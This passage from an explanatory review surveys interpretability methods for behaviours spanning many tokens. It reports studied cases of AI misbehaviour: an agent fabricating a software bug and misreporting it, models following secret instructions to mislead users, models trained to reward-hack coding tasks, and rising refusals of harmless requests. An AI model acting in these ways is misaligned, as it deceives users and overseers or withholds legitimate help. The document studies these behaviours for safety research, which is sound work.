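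The drop in the signal probably isn't the whole explanation. By the paper's normalised measure, the drop was over nine times as large in the 8B model's comparison as in the 7B model's, yet the 7B model gave more unsafe responses. The word "Safety" also directs the model towards the topic of safety, so it may help without repairing whatever caused the drop.

The researchers then trained a new vector to use at this position, because the vocabulary might not contain the best word. Unsafe responses from the 8B model fell to 2.2%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.2% to 11.6%. The 7B model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 13.2% to 37.2%.

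Recent training methods deliberately place the decision later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before it answers. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token where the model states its decision, and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts, but little on general ones. Researchers have to find where such models make the decision before they can score it with one token.

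### Partial compliance and late harm

A refusal score treats the response as a choice between two outcomes, but real responses can mix them.

| Response to a harmful request | First token suggests | Stock refusal phrase present | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and stops | Refusal | Yes | No |
| Refuses, then helps anyway | Refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a vague or useless answer | Compliance | No | No |
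| Reasons first, then refuses | Compliance | Yes | No |
| Starts harmlessly, then gives harmful details | Compliance | No | Yes |

Arditi and colleagues give examples of the second and third kinds, which is why they used a safety classifier as well as a search for stock refusal phrases. Searching the full response for these phrases corrects the first-token score only for the model that reasons before refusing. The search still misclassifies a model that apologises and then helps, and one that gives a harmless response without using the phrases.

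Both refusal measures correctly count the last kind of response as a non-refusal, but they would count an answer that stayed harmless to the end the same way. They also don't distinguish an answer with one dangerous detail from one with a complete set of instructions.

A judge that evaluates the whole response can detect harmful content that appears late, though it also makes mistakes. The language-model judge that Kumar and colleagues used matched human judgments on 93.0% of 200 responses. But their measure of suppression stopped at position 128, so it would miss a change that began later.

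## Behaviours that unfold over many tokens

Readers can usually recognise a refusal from its opening words, but a dishonest progress report can begin like an honest one. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, may show only after many lines of code. A plan may show only in how a model's later words fit its earlier ones. If interpretability methods work best on single tokens, researchers may be neglecting behaviours that take many tokens to appear. To judge that claim, we have to separate measuring a behaviour from explaining how a model produces it.

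### Measured often, explained less often

Researchers often study behaviour across whole transcripts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing body of work that classifies the failures of AI agents, locates the step where a task went wrong and helps developers debug agents. Researchers can count such failures regardless of how many tokens each one spans.

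Most work on agents doesn't look for causes inside the language model, and researchers who do look inside models have largely used toy tasks, short prompts or fixed templates. TransformerLens, a software package for interpretability research, limits Qwen3 models to 2,048 tokens by default.

Circuit methods generally start from a behaviour that a researcher can express as one next-token prediction. This fits Sun's impression that almost all work in the field concerns one-token outputs. A lack of interest in longer behaviours doesn't explain this focus, since *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition first among the field's goals. We know of no count of papers by output length that would test Sun's impression, but one would be feasible, since Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 papers for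 how they reported number tokens.

### Tracing one output token

An attribution graph maps the steps by which a model gets from a prompt to an output, usually a single token. Most of its nodes are features, which researchers find with tools such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, the features, using only a few at a time. Because so few are active at once, a person can often label each one, for example as "Texas" or "enthusiastic tone".

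Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, that imitates the model's feed-forward networks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active at each token position and layer.
2. Choose an output token and estimate how much each active feature contributed to it, directly or through other features.
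3. Remove the nodes and connections that contributed little.
4. Group related features by hand, then suppress or replace a group in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

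The researchers also found evidence of planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model finished the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions.

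A one-token method can reveal a plan that spans a whole line of a poem. It worked because the plan ended in a particular word, which gave the researchers a place to start tracing. A plan to mislead a user over several turns may have no such word. Even for poems, the researchers found features for planned words only about half the time. The model may not have planned the other poems, or the tool may have missed the features.

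Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why it attended to one earlier word and not another. The researchers warn that a safety audit that found no problem using their methods would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe, because the methods could easily miss a problem.

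Long texts make the graphs unwieldy. If a text has $N$ tokens and a researcher examines $L$ layers with $k$ active features at each position, the number of candidate nodes is about

$$N \times L \times k$$

The number of connections can grow even faster, because each node can influence many later ones. The researcher then has to repeat the analysis for each output token that needs explaining.

### One set of features per turn

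Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce the number of nodes by describing a whole turn of conversation at once. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in the turn,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

where $T$ is the set of token positions in the turn and $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$, and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Each turn then has one set of features per layer, however long it is.

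For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, with four layers and 128 features at a time, this gives about 5,000 candidate nodes (10 × 4 × 128), compared with 128,000 for ordinary features (250 × 4 × 128).

Averaging also helps reveal properties of the whole response. In one real conversation, a chatbot wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when it is 88. When the researchers ran this reply through Qwen-2.5-7B, the turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". An ordinary sparse autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, and none concerned the error. A language model judged which feature lists described a turn more completely, and turn-averaged features won 87.9% of their comparisons.

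Averaging loses detail about individual tokens and where they occur. When the judge used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the best ordinary ones. A feature with a strength of 10 at one token in a 250-token turn adds only 0.04 to the average, so one false sentence in a long, otherwise honest answer could be hard to detect.

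Der and colleagues also trained a combined version, in which half the features reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. Graphs built with this version explained more of the model's computation than graphs built with either kind of feature alone, but its feature lists described turns less completely.

Their main example was a 14-turn conversation from the same collection, in which a chatbot first refused, then complied, and finally wrote repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million connections. After pruning it to about 1,300 nodes, they traced the repetition back to features in earlier turns for nuclear weapons, AI safety disclaimers and attempts to override safety rules. When they used ordinary features instead, they traced it to chemical names and JSON, a data format.

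This is encouraging because the explanation started from a property of the whole turn rather than a chosen token. However, the researchers assembled it by hand for one conversation. A more controlled test paired a system prompt containing 12 paragraphs of instructions with eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. The target paragraph's share of the attribution rose for all eight questions, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, and ordinary features did about as well.

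### Failures with no single wrong turn

Tan and colleagues tried to explain failures on standard benchmarks, including GAIA2, which tests agents on long tasks with tools such as calendars and file systems. For each failure, they looked for the first token that led the model towards it and a replacement that would have prevented it. They then traced the logit difference between the two tokens back to the words in the prompt.

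Four language models proposed candidates for the wrong token, and people checked the results. The researchers required that the model recover when it continued from the replacement token. They also required a logit difference above 1, which means the model originally assigned the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the replacement.

Only 17.0% of the 300 GAIA2 failures (about 51) met these conditions. The GAIA2 inputs averaged 12,374 tokens, but results on the other benchmarks suggest that length was not the problem.

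| Benchmark | Average input tokens | Failures | Usable | Dropped for lack of a valid replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (agent tasks) | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 54 | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| EvalPlus (code) | 169 | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 116 | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |

The counts for each exclusion reason don't add up exactly to the totals. IFEval, which has very short prompts, lost about as many cases as GAIA2, mostly for the same reason. In EvalPlus, the researchers excluded another 43.3% of cases because they couldn't identify the wrong token.

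The method applies only to failures that depend on one token. If an agent chooses the wrong tool, a different first token in the tool's name might fix the task, but if it gradually loses track of what the user wanted, there may be no token to replace. The strict condition also excludes cases where a better token existed and the model was too weak to make use of it. The 17.0% therefore doesn't measure the share of agent failures that depend on a single choice.

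A different tokenizer would not solve this problem, because a bad plan that takes forty words to write would still take many steps if every word were a single token. In one coding example, by contrast, the model wrote the single token "(a" where the single token "(min" would have been right. If the tokenizer had split off the bracket, the researchers could still have compared "a" with "min" one position later.

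For GAIA2, IFEval and EvalPlus, a map of which prompt words favoured the wrong token was enough to explain most of the usable cases. Asked for a travel itinerary without commas, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma because the word "commas" in the instruction had too little influence, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B the same word clearly counted against writing one. Across 60 failures from the four benchmarks, masking an average of 1.7 prompt tokens changed the wrong prediction every time.

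Changing one prediction doesn't show that the model would then finish the task, and many mathematics failures remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or steps next, to capture failures that build up over several steps.

### Sentences and chains of reasoning

Other researchers have already moved to larger units. *Thought Anchors* examines the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and treats each sentence as one unit. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses three methods to find the sentences that matter most:

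- **Resampling.** The model continues from a given sentence, or from one with a different meaning, and the researchers compare the final answers over 100 continuations.
- **Attention.** They look for sentences that receive unusually strong attention from all later sentences, through a small set of attention heads.
- **Suppression.** They block attention to one sentence and measure how the model's predictions change in each later one.

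Suppose 80% of continuations reach the right answer after "Let me convert this to decimal first", but only 50% do when a different sentence replaces it. The decimal sentence is then important, even if it contains no part of the answer. All three methods gave evidence that a few sentences influence the reasoning far more than others, typically those in which the model plans its next step or backtracks from an earlier one.

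Resampling doesn't require a one-token answer or access to the model's internals, but it takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a text of 100 sentences requires 10,000 continuations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the attention method, which needs less computation, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and labelled the sentences with a language model. Many influential sentences again involved planning or self-checking. This supports the original finding, although it relies on the same way of scoring sentences.

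Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer, even though it can influence everything the model writes next. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the whole text that a model generates. Their graph has a node for each token or, to save computation, each sentence. It follows indirect influence, which earlier methods of this kind ignored. Suppose a question contains facts A and B, and the model writes one reasoning sentence before its answer:

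| Text the model writes | Influence of fact A | Influence of fact B | Influence of the reasoning sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning sentence | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Answer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Counting only direct influence, B has no effect on the answer. If we include the route through the reasoning sentence, B's influence is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and A's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. For a text of any length, the total is

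$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ is the table of direct influences (with a row and column for every piece of text) and $I$ is the identity matrix. This improved the accuracy of several existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average. But it assumes that influence is never negative, and that it simply multiplies along each route and adds up across routes. Walker and Ewetz present it as a way to trace influence through the text, not as a direct account of the model's internal computation.

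*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) looks inside the model, starting with an attribution graph for the final answer token. It then builds another graph for each generated token that contributed, and continues until it reaches the question. Merging the graphs gives a map of the whole chain of reasoning.

The method explains a long chain one token at a time, so longer reasoning takes more compute. Each example took between half an hour and three hours on one H200 chip, with models of at most eight billion parameters. The method also has to start from a final answer token, which a mathematics problem has but a misleading report usually lacks.

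### Single-token directions and honest reports

A behaviour can unfold over many tokens even if each concept that drives it has a one-word name. The best evidence for this comes from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction inside the model, and they used these directions to study honesty in Claude Haiku 4.5.

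The researchers first trained the model indirectly. They collected partly finished tasks, stopped each one at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model learned to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles. Training changed only how it answered these questions, and the later tests never asked for a reflection.

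One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, then created one by editing the code. Haiku had to write a brief progress report. A language model graded the reports from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training.

The lens showed that words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" had become more active before the trained model wrote its report. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 176 such tokens, and the dishonesty score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model had no effect, so removing them doesn't make every model less honest.

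A second test used 100 short role-plays in which the system prompt contained a secret instruction to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to increase a lawyer's fees. For this test, the researchers removed 63 directions.

| Test | Original model | Original, directions removed | Trained model | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 long transcripts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
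| 100 role-plays | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions undid about five sixths of the improvement (0.15 of 0.18). In the second it undid just over half (0.18 of 0.33), but that probably overstates their role, because the original model also became more deceptive without them, by 0.10. With the directions removed from both models, the trained one still scored 0.25 lower, so most of its advantage remained. This remaining advantage may depend on words outside the researchers' list of ethical terms, or on changes that the lens can't detect.

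The first result is still strong evidence that single-token directions can help explain behaviour across a whole response. The researchers didn't have to reduce honesty to one output token, because the grader read the full report. But only the input was long. Another agent had already faked the bug, and Haiku had to decide how to describe it in a short summary, so the experiment doesn't explain how an agent comes to fabricate a result during a long task.

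In the same paper's example of reward hacking, Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of a model from a project that had trained it to cheat on coding tasks. They forced each response to begin with "I" and applied the lens to that token. When a user asked for code to check credit-card numbers, the lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the three versions that had learned about cheating, while the unmodified model's list was unremarkable.

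These words were already common when the model had only read documents about cheating. They became more common after it learned to cheat in training, and less common, though still present, after safety training. The lens therefore detected a general disposition before the model wrote any code, but it didn't show how the model would carry out a particular cheat, or even whether it would cheat on that request.

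### Rival explanations for the gap

Mechanisms behind long behaviours get less attention for at least four other reasons, all of which would remain even if every word were one token.

The amount of computation required is the easiest to demonstrate. By the formula above, an ordinary attribution graph over four layers would have about 6.3 million candidate nodes for an average GAIA2 input. When Tan and colleagues timed the main step of their own graph method on Qwen3-0.6B, a text 24 times as long took about 53 times as long to process. A tokenizer that splits text more finely adds to the computation by producing more positions. But with half as many tokens, the GAIA2 input would still produce over three million nodes.

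Besides averaging, researchers have found other ways to reduce the computation needed. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each patch. The estimates are less exact, but researchers can use them to decide which components to test properly.

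The lack of an agreed right answer is harder to get around. For a sum, a researcher can compare the logit of 57 with the logit of 58. But an honest report can be written in many ways, so a judge has to assess the whole text. A circuit found this way can't be more reliable than the judge, and judges can be unreliable. Der and colleagues found that one language-model judge preferred turn-averaged features 83.1% of the time under one setup, but only 49.1% of the time, no better than chance, when they supplied the beginning of its answer.

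Activation patching also needs matched prompts, which are easy to write when the only change is replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". It's much harder to write a second version of a 12,000-token transcript in which the agent has no reason to deceive anyone but everything else stays the same. Haklay and colleagues showed that the two versions don't have to match token by token, but their role labels still only work for prompts with a common outline.

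Some studies avoid matched prompts. Tan and colleagues compare two possible outputs for one prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues compare a model before and after training on the same transcripts. The second approach seems more promising for deception because it doesn't require a decisive token, though it requires a training method that changes the behaviour.

Finally, models could not carry out long tasks until recently. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small in 2022, and it could not do long agent tasks, so there was no way to study how it failed or cheated on them. Computing constraints also limited Tan and colleagues to small models, which are less able to recover from a mistake. If weak models were the main obstacle, work on long behaviours should have increased as models improved. The studies of sentences, turns and agent failures all date from 2025 and 2026, which fits this explanation.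 However, the tools improved over the same period, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.
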